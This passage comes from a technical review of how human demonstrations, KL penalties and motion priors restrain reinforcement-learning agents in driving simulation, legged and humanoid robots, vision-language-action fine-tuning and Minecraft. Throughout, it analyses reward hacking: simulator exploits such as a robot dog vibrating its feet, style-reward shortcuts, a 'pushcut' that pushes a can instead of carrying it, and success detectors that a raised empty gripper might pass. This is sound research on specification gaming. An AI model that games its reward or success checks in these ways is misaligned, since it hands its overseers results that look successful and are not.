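| Human data in the anchor | At-fault collisions, replayed drivers | At-fault collisions, reacting cars | Arrived without incident, reacting cars |
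|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 90.8% |

The anchor nearly halved at-fault collisions with replayed drivers but helped much less when the other cars reacted. With three hours of data, the improvement was smaller than the margin of error. One explanation is that the reactive cars make room for an aggressive car, as real drivers do. If so, log replay exaggerates how badly an unanchored agent would fare. But the reactive cars only follow a lane and keep a gap, so driving like a human may be of little use around them.

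A low collision rate in log replay proves little by itself. Agents trained directly against the recordings became good at avoiding traffic that never responds. Their at-fault collision rate was only 0.2 to 0.3% in log replay, lower than that of any anchored self-play agent, but it rose to between 0.8 and 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves.

The figure of 30 minutes of human data also excludes the recorded traffic that supplied the maps, starting positions and destinations. The 50,000 nine-second scenes amount to 125 hours of it. The variety of scenes mattered more than the anchor. With the 30-minute anchor but only 10 training scenes, 14% of the agents' runs with replayed drivers ended in an at-fault collision, compared with 0.7% with 50,000 scenes. Maps and positions are cheaper to collect than clean examples of human actions, so needing fewer demonstrations is still a real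 saving, but a developer with only half an hour of driving data could not reproduce these results.

### GIGAFLOW: natural driving without human data

The obvious alternative to anchoring to human data is a better reward. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), including Vinitsky, trained the GIGAFLOW agent without any recorded driving. The agent covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days, on eight artificial town maps that the simulator stretched, skewed and flipped at random.

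The reward favours reaching goals and staying centred in the lane and aligned with it. It penalises collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and harsh acceleration. All simulated drivers use the same network, but each is given random weights for these reward terms and observes only its own. A cautious driver may therefore meet one that runs red lights or, occasionally, one that will drive against traffic.

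GIGAFLOW randomises the drivers so widely that an agent can't rely on any one convention that only its copies share. Human drivers may then fall within the range of driving it can handle. An anchor addresses the same weakness of self-play by making the copies resemble people.

This worked very well by the usual tests. GIGAFLOW beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In one set of 44,097 scenes based on recorded traffic, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged that their agent was to blame for five, which it could have avoided. In traffic made up only of its own copies, all set to drive safely, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. This last figure is weak evidence of how well the agent would drive among people, because it only measures how well the copies drive with each other.

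The agent's realism score was 0.62. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present this as surprisingly human-like for an agent trained without human driving data, and it beat several imitation models. The score is well below those of the anchored agents and also below those of other unanchored agents, although the projects used different test set-ups. Some of the gap may also come from the metric, which favours agents that reproduce what particular drivers did.

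Researchers disagree about how much engineering the reward required. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic and say they avoided delicate terms, but Cornelisse and colleagues consider tuning nine terms laborious and brittle.

Three projects from 2026 continue in this direction. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW with open-source software, with the aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. Its agents did not match GIGAFLOW's performance, which suggests that the method is hard to reproduce, but the team confirmed that varying the reward weights produces varied driving. *TerraZero* (2026) also uses no demonstrations. It criticises HR-PPO for limiting agents to the recorded range of behaviour when self-play could explore beyond it, and *SPACeR* for needing a separate reference model. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*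 (2026) gives agents camera-like images instead of lists of nearby cars. It also replaces reinforcement learning with a method based on DAgger, in which the learner acts and a teacher supplies the right action in each situation the learner reaches.

### What to write down and what to copy

Whether an anchor or a detailed reward is better probably depends on the driving habit. Keeping to the correct side of the road is easy to specify in a reward, because the map gives each lane a direction. GIGAFLOW's benchmarks included places with left-hand and right-hand traffic, and the same agent drove in both. Stopping at red lights is also easy to specify, and an explicit penalty is safer than relying on half an hour of recordings to include enough red lights.

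Following distance, pace and when to give way are much harder to put into a formula, and these habits improved in spiced self-play. In the videos, anchored cars kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded at junctions. A reward term for gaps would have to specify a distance for every speed and situation, whereas the clone learned approximate gaps from 200 short clips. But the anchor also copies unwanted behavior, such as the extra departures from the road that appeared in both the 2024 and the 2026 experiments.

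A designer could use both approaches, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining large-scale self-play with recorded driving. Cornelisse and colleagues propose using some of GIGAFLOW's randomisation to make their own agents more cautious. They kept their reward simple to isolate the effect of the human data, which was right for the experiment, but a designer building a real car need not do the same. None of these experiments adds an anchor to a GIGAFLOW-style reward, so it is unclear how much the anchor would still contribute.

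None of the studies put their agents in traffic with human drivers, so it is also unclear whether any of the agents could share a road with people. A recorded driver can't react to an agent by hesitating, waving it through or losing patience. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real driving can show whether their agents are compatible with people, and they suggest starting with a safer test in which people drive alongside the agents in virtual reality.

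## Robot experiments: how demonstrations change the way machines move

The driving agents ran only in simulation, but engineers often train a robot's policy in simulation and then run it on a real machine. Every simulator has some errors in its physics, such as in how it models a foot hitting the ground, and reinforcement learning can find movements that work only because of those errors. The simulated reward is therefore a proxy for how well the real robot moves.

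*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulators were neural networks trained on recordings of the robot walking, and none of the 10,000 recorded rows showed a fall. While policies trained inside these simulators, the simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes outside the simulators. The policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than those of the original developers' policy.

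Demonstrations might prevent this by keeping a policy close to movements a real body can make. They might also just help the policy learn faster, which would be useful even in a perfect simulator.

### A robot hand with 25 demonstrations

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given angle, unlatch and open a door, and hammer in a nail. Their method, DAPG, uses 25 successful demonstrations of each task. For all but the pen task, people gave the demonstrations in virtual reality, wearing a glove that tracked their fingers. The pen task was hard to demonstrate without a sense of touch, so its demonstrations came from a policy that had already learned the task by reinforcement learning.

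DAPG begins by cloning the demonstrations. The clones usually failed. The hammer clone, for example, could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Reinforcement learning then continues from the clone, using the gradient

g = Σ_agent ∇ln π(a|s) · A(s,a) + Σ_demo ∇ln π(a|s) · w_k

w_k = 0.1 · 0.95^k · A_max

The first sum covers the agent's own actions, and A is the advantage. The second sum is a cloning loss on the demonstrations. Its weight depends on A_max, the largest advantage in the agent's latest data, and on k, the number of training iterations so far. Once the agent can pick up the hammer, this term still provides examples of hitting the nail. Relative to A_max, the weight halves about every 14 iterations, because the demonstrations help early in training but could limit the agent once it performs as well as they do.

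The table gives the hours of simulated robot time needed to reach 90% success. A shaped reward adds hand-written rewards for partial progress.

| Task | Demonstrations, reward for success only | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never learned |
| Hammer | 6.1 | 50 | Never learned |
| Door | 4.7 | 16.2 | Never learned |
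| Pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

With human demonstrations, the agent learned 3.5 to 17 times faster than with a shaped reward. The 29-fold gain on the pen task is less impressive because a trained policy provided the demonstrations, and the reported hours don't include the time spent training it.

The agents trained on shaped rewards also moved strangely. They gripped the hammer awkwardly, bent the wrist oddly to undo the latch, and picked up the ball with a finger in a position the researchers call "socially unacceptable". The DAPG agents' movements looked more human, although Rajeswaran and colleagues judged this from video rather than measuring it.

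Researchers tested robustness in the ball task by changing the object's mass and size after training. The DAPG policy coped with a wider range of objects than the agent trained with a shaped reward. When the object also varied during training, the shaped-reward agent failed to learn in a comparable time, while DAPG learned and became even more robust. This robustness did not extend to new positions. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) reports that a DAPG policy succeeded more than 95% of the time within the 30-centimetre-wide region where it had trained, but only 69% of the time across a 50-centimetre workspace.

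DAPG therefore provides good evidence for faster learning but little evidence about exploits. The odd grips were unrealistic, but they completed the task, so they were not necessarily harmful. Without a real hand, it was impossible to tell whether they relied on errors in the simulator. The shaped reward may also have caused some of their oddness, since the comparison changed both the reward and the demonstrations.

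The ball policy reached 90% success after 52 iterations, by which point the demonstration weight had decayed to 7% of its starting level. The human style probably survived because abandoning it would not have earned the agent more reward for success. An exploit that earned more reward would be a much harder test of such a low weight.

### A classifier that scores movement

Motion capture records how a body moved but not the commands that moved it, so a robot has no actions to clone. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, use a discriminator instead. They call it an adversarial motion prior. It looks at two consecutive states, s and s′, including the joints' angles and speeds and the positions of the hands and feet. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for recorded movements and towards −1 for the agent's. The agent earns a style reward of

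r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25 · (D(s,s′) − 1)²]

The style reward is 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. Peng and colleagues weight the style and task rewards equally.

They cite a result that this kind of training minimises a chi-squared divergence between the recorded movements and the agent's. This resembles the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues but lacks the same guarantee, because the style reward cannot fall below zero. Once D reaches −1, the agent loses nothing more by moving even less like the recordings, so a sufficiently large task reward can outweigh the lost style reward.

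In tests with simulated characters, the motion prior produced much more lifelike movement than training without motion data, with comparable task performance. Peng and colleagues do not claim that the prior made learning faster. Characters could also move in ways that none of the recorded clips showed. For example, one fell forwards and tucked into a roll to get up sooner.

Robots performed worse when the recordings did not match the task. In one task, a humanoid had to move at speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second. Trained with 434 seconds of recordings of people walking, jogging and running, it scored 0.90 out of 1. With only walking clips it scored 0.46, because it never ran, and with only running clips it scored 0.63, because it could not move slowly enough. Even with varied recordings, an agent tends to copy a few of the movements and ignore others that might suit the task better.

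The style reward is also a proxy, and agents can find shortcuts in it. When the discriminator did not receive joint speeds, a character meant to imitate a roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Another character, meant to do a front flip, shuffled forwards to avoid falling, even though its discriminator had all the usual inputs.

### A robot dog that learned from a real one

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) used the method on a real four-legged robot, the A1, in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. Their recordings were of a German Shepherd and lasted only 4.5 seconds, so the experiment tests anchoring to an animal with a body roughly like the robot's rather than a human.

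The task reward was for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The researchers compared this reward alone with the same reward plus 13 hand-written style terms, which penalise things like large torques and sudden changes of action, and with the same reward plus the motion prior. The energy cost in the table is power divided by the product of weight and speed. All the figures come from simulation.

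| Commanded speed (m/s) | Task reward only: speed | Hand-written terms: speed | Motion prior: speed | Task reward only: energy cost | Hand-written terms: energy cost | Motion prior: energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

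With the task reward alone, the robot moved by vibrating its feet violently against the ground, using very high joint speeds and large torques that the simulator allowed. This policy matched the commanded speed best at three of the four speeds, but it used roughly 5 to 13 times as much energy as the policy with the motion prior. Escontrela and colleagues considered it too violent to run on the real robot. The policy with the motion prior ran on the real A1 and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed jumped from 1 to 2 metres per second.

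This is much clearer evidence that the anchor suppresses exploits than the hand experiments provide. A specific exploit of the simulator appears without the anchor and disappears with it, and the difference is visible in energy use, which was not part of the task reward. The exploit would almost certainly fail on hardware, but that is still a prediction. The method also starts training episodes in poses from the dog recordings, which may have helped separately from the style reward. The study does not compare how fast the policies learned.

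But the hand-written terms stopped the vibration too. On their own, they achieved 92 to 96% of the motion prior's reduction in energy cost. The dog recordings lowered the cost by a further 21 to 32%, and the robot then ran 4 to 10% slower than commanded. The main advantage of the recordings may be that they save an engineer from tuning 13 separate terms.

### Humanoids with and without human motion

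In the best-measured recent comparison on a humanoid, every policy already had hand-written terms. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The basic reward had 14 terms, including penalties for energy use and abrupt actions. Some policies also had a motion prior based on 127 clips of people walking, which made up 10% of the total reward. The study's main aim was to test a training aid that tilts gravity early on, as if the robot were walking downhill, and later removes the tilt. These are the energy costs on the real robot:

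| Direction | No human motion | Human motion | Tilted gravity, no human motion | Tilted gravity and human motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 0.581 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.436 |
| Backwards | 0.614 | 0.499 | 0.622 | 0.499 |
| Sideways | 0.587 | 0.489 | 0.585 | 0.406 |

When the robot walked forwards, the human-motion prior reduced its energy use by 10% without the tilt training and by 21% with it. The robot also stood more upright and swung its arms more naturally. The researchers tested only one policy of each kind, over two to six walks in each direction, so the exact reductions are uncertain. Simulations with three training runs per condition support the forward result. Policies with the prior tended to walk more slowly, but the prior alone still reduced simulated energy use by about 12% at matched speeds.

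The prior also made the robot less reliable. In simulation, without the tilt training, it raised the average speed error from 0.11 to 0.26 metres per second. The robot failed to make progress in 16% of forward-walking episodes, compared with 0.02% without the prior, although this rate varied widely between training runs. Tilt training reduced the failure rate to about 5%.

The policies without human data also walked on the real G1, so the experiment does not show that the prior suppressed an exploit. The hand-written terms had presumably prevented any exploit that would have stopped the robot from walking. The study also does not show that human motion sped up learning. Policies with a simple reward for moving within a range of speeds took steady steps after 1,700 to 2,600 training updates, compared with about 7,000 for policies without it. Hand-written terms can also create problems. When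 Choi and colleagues penalised motor work in tilted gravity but left out the speed-range reward, some policies moved along on one leg.

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combined human style with reliability more successfully. The researchers first trained a policy on about three hours of human motion, then continued reinforcement learning with commands that the recordings did not cover, while still rewarding the policy for matching the human data. Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1 robot then walked with a heel-to-toe roll, and with straighter knees and quieter steps than under a policy trained without human data. The policy without human data was already capable, and the two were comparable in robustness and response to commands, so the gain was mostly in how the robot moved. Zhang and colleagues argue that people find familiar movements easier to anticipate, which would make this gait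 better suited to use around people.

A human gait may still be a poor fit for a robot's body. With the prior, the knees' share of the positive work done by the G1's main leg joints fell from 31% to 17%, close to the human range of 14 to 17%. The ankles' share rose from 5% to 11%, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Part of this gap exists because the robot lacks tendons, which store and return energy in a human leg. To avoid the mismatch between human gaits and robot bodies, *GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no human recordings and builds running from the robot's own walking policy. It reports faster learning and better gaits than when the robot imitates people.

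Designers who want efficiency or balance can also train for them directly. *ECO* (2026) sets an explicit limit on energy use, which reduced the motor power of BRUCE, a real humanoid robot, to less than half that of a standard PPO policy at similar speeds. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the discriminator but has it compare the robot's forces, foot contacts and momentum with those of reference movements computed by an optimiser. The resulting policy withstood pushes about 17% stronger than one trained with an ordinary motion prior, and recovered in roughly half the time.

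## Robot experiments: fine-tuning large pretrained policies

The walking robots in the previous experiments used small networks that each learned one kind of movement. A vision-language-action model is much larger and more general. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and outputs the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it to clone robot demonstrations. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) pretrained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot.

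These clones' errors compound, they work no faster than the people who operated the robots, and collecting more demonstrations is expensive. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning after cloning. They can penalise departures from the clone, keep training on the demonstrations, let the agent make only small edits to the clone's actions, or start from the clone and train without keeping the agent close to it.

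How developers restrain a model during fine-tuning depends partly on how it produces movements. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, gives every movement on a list a probability and picks one, so a KL penalty is easy to compute. Many newer models use flow matching, which turns random noise into a smooth movement over several steps. The probability of the resulting movement is hard to calculate, so developers tend to restrain these models in other ways.

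### A penalty, replayed demonstrations or neither

*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) compares three of these options on OpenVLA. In every test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up objects and put them in the right place. The agent earned reward for progress on the task, but not for staying at a stage it had already reached. The tests covered familiar scenes and 15 altered environments, which changed the scene's appearance, the instruction or the movements required.

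Every agent was built on a version of OpenVLA that had learned from a few demonstrations. The researchers froze this network and trained only a small set of added parameters. They trained the anchor by cloning 2,000 demonstrations. One agent then trained with PPO alone, a second added a forward KL penalty towards the anchor, and a third instead added a cloning loss on the demonstrations. The fourth started from the anchor and trained with PPO alone.

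| Training | Steps | Familiar scenes | All altered scenes | Altered movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | | 82% | 62% | 46% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% | 67% |
| PPO, starting from the anchor | 1 million | 87% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO with cloning loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 77% | 79% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% | 82% |

With the KL penalty, the agent matched PPO alone after half as much practice. The cloning loss worked nearly as well. The researchers suggest that the penalty did better because the anchor gives a probability for every action, while each demonstration shows only one action.

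Penalising the agent for departing from the anchor also worked much better than starting from the anchor. When the task required altered movements, the penalised agent succeeded 79% of the time, while the agent that started from the anchor succeeded only 51% of the time, barely more than the anchor itself. The researchers think reinforcement learning has more difficulty changing parameters that already fit the demonstrations closely.

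Success in altered scenes was 77% with a starting penalty weight of 0.6, 63% with 0.3 and 52% with 0.1. The researchers conclude that stronger guidance works better, but an agent with no penalty scored 64%. Either a weak penalty is worse than none, which would be strange, or results vary a lot between training runs. The second explanation seems more likely, since the researchers trained each agent only once or twice. In that case, the 13-point advantage of the best penalty over PPO alone is also uncertain. The best weight was the highest they tried, so a higher one might work better.

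This experiment provides almost no evidence about exploits. The researchers held the penalty weight constant for 100,000 steps and then reduced it to zero by step 300,000, so the agent trained without an anchor for the last 70% of the run. If the reward had contained an exploit, the agent would have had plenty of time to find it. Keeping the weight at 0.6 throughout lowered success in familiar scenes from 93% to 86%. The demonstrations used to train the starting model came from a motion-planning program, not people.

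### SimpleVLA-RL and the pushed can

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained the policy without an anchor after cloning. A KL penalty requires a second copy of the model in memory, and they thought it might also keep the agent from exploring. They made the agent's choices more random during training and gave it a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing.

The algorithm runs the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the agent has nothing to learn from, so it needs some demonstrations to get started, but not many. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a model trained to imitate one demonstration per task succeeded 48.9% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 96.9%. With 50 demonstrations per task, the success rate after reinforcement learning was 99.1%.

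Reinforcement learning without an anchor also improved performance on real robots. Li and colleagues trained a model in simulation and tested it on four real tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 17.5% after cloning to 38.5% after reinforcement learning.

In another simulated task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the arm grasping the can, carrying it over and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the robot pushed the can into place instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut, and saw it again when the robot had to place one object beside another in a different task. Both ways of moving the can earn a reward of 1. Training probably favored pushing because it succeeded more often, since a robot can't drop a can it never picks up. Success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%.

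Whether pushcut is an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. If they only wanted the can to end up beside the pot, pushing is a legitimate new solution, like AlphaGo's Move 37. If the can were open and full of soup, or if other objects stood in the way, pushing could spill or break something and still earn full reward. I see no reason to call pushcut an exploit in the task as Li and colleagues describe it.

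The demonstrations also probably came from a program, since RoboTwin, the benchmark used here, generates its own data. So pushing may be ordinary for a person even if it is unusual for that program.

An anchor could have prevented pushcut whether or not pushcut was harmful. Suppose the clone would push the can once in a thousand attempts, pushing succeeds 60% of the time and grasping succeeds 30% of the time. If this choice is a single decision, a reverse KL penalty makes the agent push about 2% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 96% of the time when λ is 0.03. Neither weight depends on whether the can is full. If lifting matters, a success check that requires the can to leave the table is more reliable. A temporary penalty like the one in the July comparison might only have delayed the discovery of pushcut.

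Dropping the KL penalty can also make training unstable. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL did poorly at folding a shirt and that its training updates sometimes became enormous. The paper attributes this to the missing penalty. But SimpleVLA-RL does not officially support flow-matching models, so the missing penalty may not be the only reason.

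### Learning from labelled attempts on real robots

Amin and colleagues use a flow-matching model and keep it near its data without computing a KL penalty. Their method, RECAP, has three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. An operator can also take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Comparing its predictions before and after an action gives the action's advantage.
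3. The policy trains on all the data by supervised learning, with an extra text input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections always count as positive.

When the robot later performs the task, it receives the "positive" label and produces the kind of action that went with that label in the data. By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy is

π(a) = π_ref(a) · P(positive | a) / P(positive)

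where π_ref is the mixture of human and robot behaviour in the data, and all the probabilities are for the current situation. P(positive | a) can't exceed one, so no action can become more than 1/P(positive) times as likely as it was in the data. If 40% of the actions in a situation have a positive label, the limit is 2.5 times. This is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.4, and it has the same weakness, because the factors multiply over a long task. It also holds only if the network learns these probabilities accurately.

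The reference policy π_ref also changes, because each round adds the robot's own attempts to the data. A trick that people never used could become part of π_ref and then get more common. Amin and colleagues limit this drift by restarting from the original pretrained model in every round. Human labels also help, because a trick spreads only if it wrongly gets a good rating from the person judging it or the network that estimates progress.

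The main tests all used real robots. Adding the robot's own experience to training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On a simpler laundry task, RECAP did far better than PPO trained on the same data. But PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current policy, so relying on stored data may have put it at a disadvantage.

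Another experiment targeted a specific error in the cloned policy, which often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. The policy could improve while staying near the data because it already got the collar right some of the time. RECAP would be less likely to discover a behavior like pushcut if the data contained no pushing. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores little beyond the policy's own randomness and human corrections.

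### Real demonstrations as an anchor for practice in simulation

Practice on real robots is slow, so Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, combined simulated practice with real demonstrations. For each of four tasks, people operated a real arm to record 20 to 50 demonstrations. The researchers used these to generate 1,000 more in simulation, then cloned both sets. Finally, the model trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, with an added cloning loss on the real demonstrations. These are the average success rates on the real arm:

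| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5, a flow-matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Cloning real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the cloning loss | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Shi and colleagues tested what the real demonstrations contributed to a pick-and-place task by removing them from each training stage. The full method succeeded 81.3% of the time on the real arm. Removing the cloning loss from reinforcement learning lowered success substantially, even though the model had already cloned the real demonstrations. With no real data at either stage, the success rate was 6.3%.

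The cloning loss therefore kept simulated practice from worsening the model's performance in the real world. This resembles preventing an exploit, since success in simulation is a proxy for success on the real arm. But the simulator's objects, textures and lighting also looked different from the real ones. Without the cloning loss, the model may have forgotten how to interpret real camera images, rather than learned to exploit the simulator's physics. Shi and colleagues judged success by whether the robot completed the task, not by how it moved, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

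### Small edits to the model's actions

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use reinforcement learning to adjust the model's movements only slightly. Their large model takes time to compute a movement, and a rolling ball may be somewhere else by then. A small, fast network, often called a residual policy, takes the latest image as input and adds a correction to the planned movement.

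The large model proposes 32 short sequences of movements, and the small network edits each one. A third network estimates the value of all 64 sequences, original and edited, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. The researchers multiplied the small network's output, which runs from −1 to 1, by 0.1 for picking up a moving block and balancing a ball, and by 0.05 for kicking a ball past a moving defender. The remaining task was taking an object from another arm.

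In tests on a real robot, the method used at most ten minutes of practice per task. The first two rows of the table show results for cloned policies without reinforcement learning.

| Method | What reinforcement learning can change | Average successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | | 12.5 |
| Clone that plans while moving | | 18 |
| RLPD | A small policy trained from scratch | 4.5 |
| DSRL, planning while moving | The random noise fed into the clone | 20 |
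| Earlier edit method, planning while moving | Small edits based on an older image | 25 |
| New edit method | Small edits based on the latest image | 29 |

RLPD drew half of every training batch from demonstrations but did not use the pretrained model, and it failed every attempt at two of the tasks. Ten minutes is probably too little time to learn them from scratch. In ten simpler simulated tasks with more practice, RLPD succeeded 81.4% of the time without delay, while the new method succeeded 96.2% of the time with a delayed base policy.

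These comparisons don't show how much the limit on edits mattered, because the methods also differ in other ways. The limit applies to each edit, so over many rounds the robot could move much further from the original clone than any single edit allows. This could happen because the large model keeps training on the robot's own successful attempts. Edits that work can become part of its proposals, and the small network can then edit those.

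### Weaknesses in learned rewards and simulators

A reward of 1 for success gives an agent few opportunities to cheat, but it still depends on how success is detected. For block picking, Dong and colleagues' detector checked that the gripper was high enough and sufficiently closed for five steps in a row. By their description, an empty gripper that was raised and closed would seem to pass. The trained robot evidently did not exploit this, because a human observer checked the final tests and counted 30 successes out of 30. The small edits may have helped by keeping the robot close to a policy that already reached for the block, but the researchers did not test whether a less restricted robot would have learned to raise an empty gripper.

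Dong and colleagues did guard against another shortcut. In the ball-balancing task, the robot's recorded height drifted steadily during each attempt, so the network that estimates value could have used it to track elapsed time. They removed the height from that network's inputs. Limiting the robot's edits would not have fixed this, since the height drifted anyway.

More detailed rewards give a policy more ways to exploit them. In *TGRPO*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rewards for each stage of a simulated task, including points for approaching the right object. They kept a reverse KL penalty towards a reference policy. Their experiments focused on overall success and on how to assign credit to individual actions, so it is unclear whether the penalty stopped the policy from exploiting these rewards.

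Guo and colleagues found more serious weaknesses when they replaced most real practice with a learned simulator that generates video of what would happen after each action. Such simulators are trained mainly on successful demonstrations, so they tend to predict success even for actions that would fail. The ANYmal simulators had a similar problem because their training data contained no falls. A separate vision-language model classified each simulated attempt as a success or failure, but it was also not accurate enough.

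Guo and colleagues fixed both problems by running the policy on a real arm, recording its successes and failures, and retraining the simulator and the judge on the results. They could also make the judge stricter by raising the confidence threshold for accepting an attempt. They then trained the policy to imitate only the attempts that passed, both real and simulated. Across five kinds of real task, including opening books and scooping snacks, success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. The simulated attempts accounted for 11.6 of those points.

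A KL penalty towards the original cloned policy would probably not have been enough. Such a penalty works best when the reward is reliable for behaviour close to that policy, but here the policy often failed, and the simulator was worst at predicting failures. A robot could stay very close to the original policy, make one of that policy's usual mistakes and still be rewarded for a success the simulator had wrongly predicted.

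## Experiments on forgetting: keeping skills or preventing exploits

Fine-tuned robots often did better with a KL penalty or a behavior cloning loss, but it was seldom clear whether the added term helped by preventing forgetting or by blocking exploits of a flawed reward. Both could be true in the same project, but the two explanations lead to different predictions.

### What each explanation predicts

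Suppose the reward is exactly right. Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns, π₀ the policy with the highest J, and π_λ the policy with the highest J minus the penalty. Then

J(π₀) ≥ J(π_λ)

because no policy earns more than π₀. If training always found the best policy, a penalty could never raise the reward the agent trains on. When a penalised agent does earn more, the unpenalised agent must have got stuck short of π₀. Forgetting is one way to get stuck, so a penalty that prevents forgetting can help even when the reward is perfect. A perfect reward leaves no exploit to block. A gain under a correct reward is therefore evidence that the penalty preserves skills, or helps training in some other way, but it is no evidence that the penalty makes an agent safer.

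The explanations also lead to different predictions about substitutes for the penalty. If the problem is forgetting, rehearsing stored examples of the old skills or protecting the network weights those skills depend on should work about as well. Neither substitute does much to prevent an exploit in situations the stored examples don't cover, since an agent can learn an exploit without losing its old skills.

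Finally, removing the penalty late in training should do little harm if the penalty was protecting skills that the agent now uses regularly, but if it was blocking an exploit, removing it should allow the agent to learn that exploit.

### A diamond pickaxe in ten minutes

In the Minecraft experiment from *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, agents had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe in a new world, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. Agents earned points for every item along the way, with more for later items. A log earned an eighth of a point, a crafting table 1 point, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8.

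Random key presses achieve almost nothing in Minecraft, so OpenAI's researchers replaced the usual entropy bonus with a forward KL penalty to the frozen clone. An agent with no reason to prefer one action would then act like a person instead of at random. The penalty weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending near 0.027. The researchers had found that a high weight kept the agent from pursuing the reward, while a low one failed to protect its skills.

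The penalised agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players given the same goal. Human players made the diamond pickaxe in 12% of episodes, nearly five times as often as the agent. The unpenalised agent never obtained anything beyond the four basic items that its clone could obtain before reinforcement learning. These are worth at most 4 points in total, while the penalised agent earned about 25.

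This result fits the forgetting explanation. The penalty raised the training reward, and the agent still performed well after the penalty's weight had fallen to about a seventh of its starting value. But the researchers inferred the forgetting from the stalled progress. They did not test directly whether the unpenalised agent could still smelt iron when given ore and a furnace. The penalty may also have helped by guiding exploration or by keeping training stable. The two agents trained at different learning rates, because the unpenalised agent did not learn to collect logs at the standard rate. The researchers gave it the best of five other rates, which was about a seventh as high. Each result comes from a single training run.

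The penalty could not preserve a skill that the clone barely had. The successful agent started from a clone that had extra training on early-game videos. Another agent had the same penalty but started from the general clone, and it never learned to smelt iron.

### How an agent forgets what it has not reached

In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues tested directly for forgetting by placing agents in the later parts of a task at different points during training.

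Their simplest example shows how forgetting happens. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then walks left to go home. It observes the number −c on the way out and +c on the way back, and moves right with probability

σ(w · o + b)

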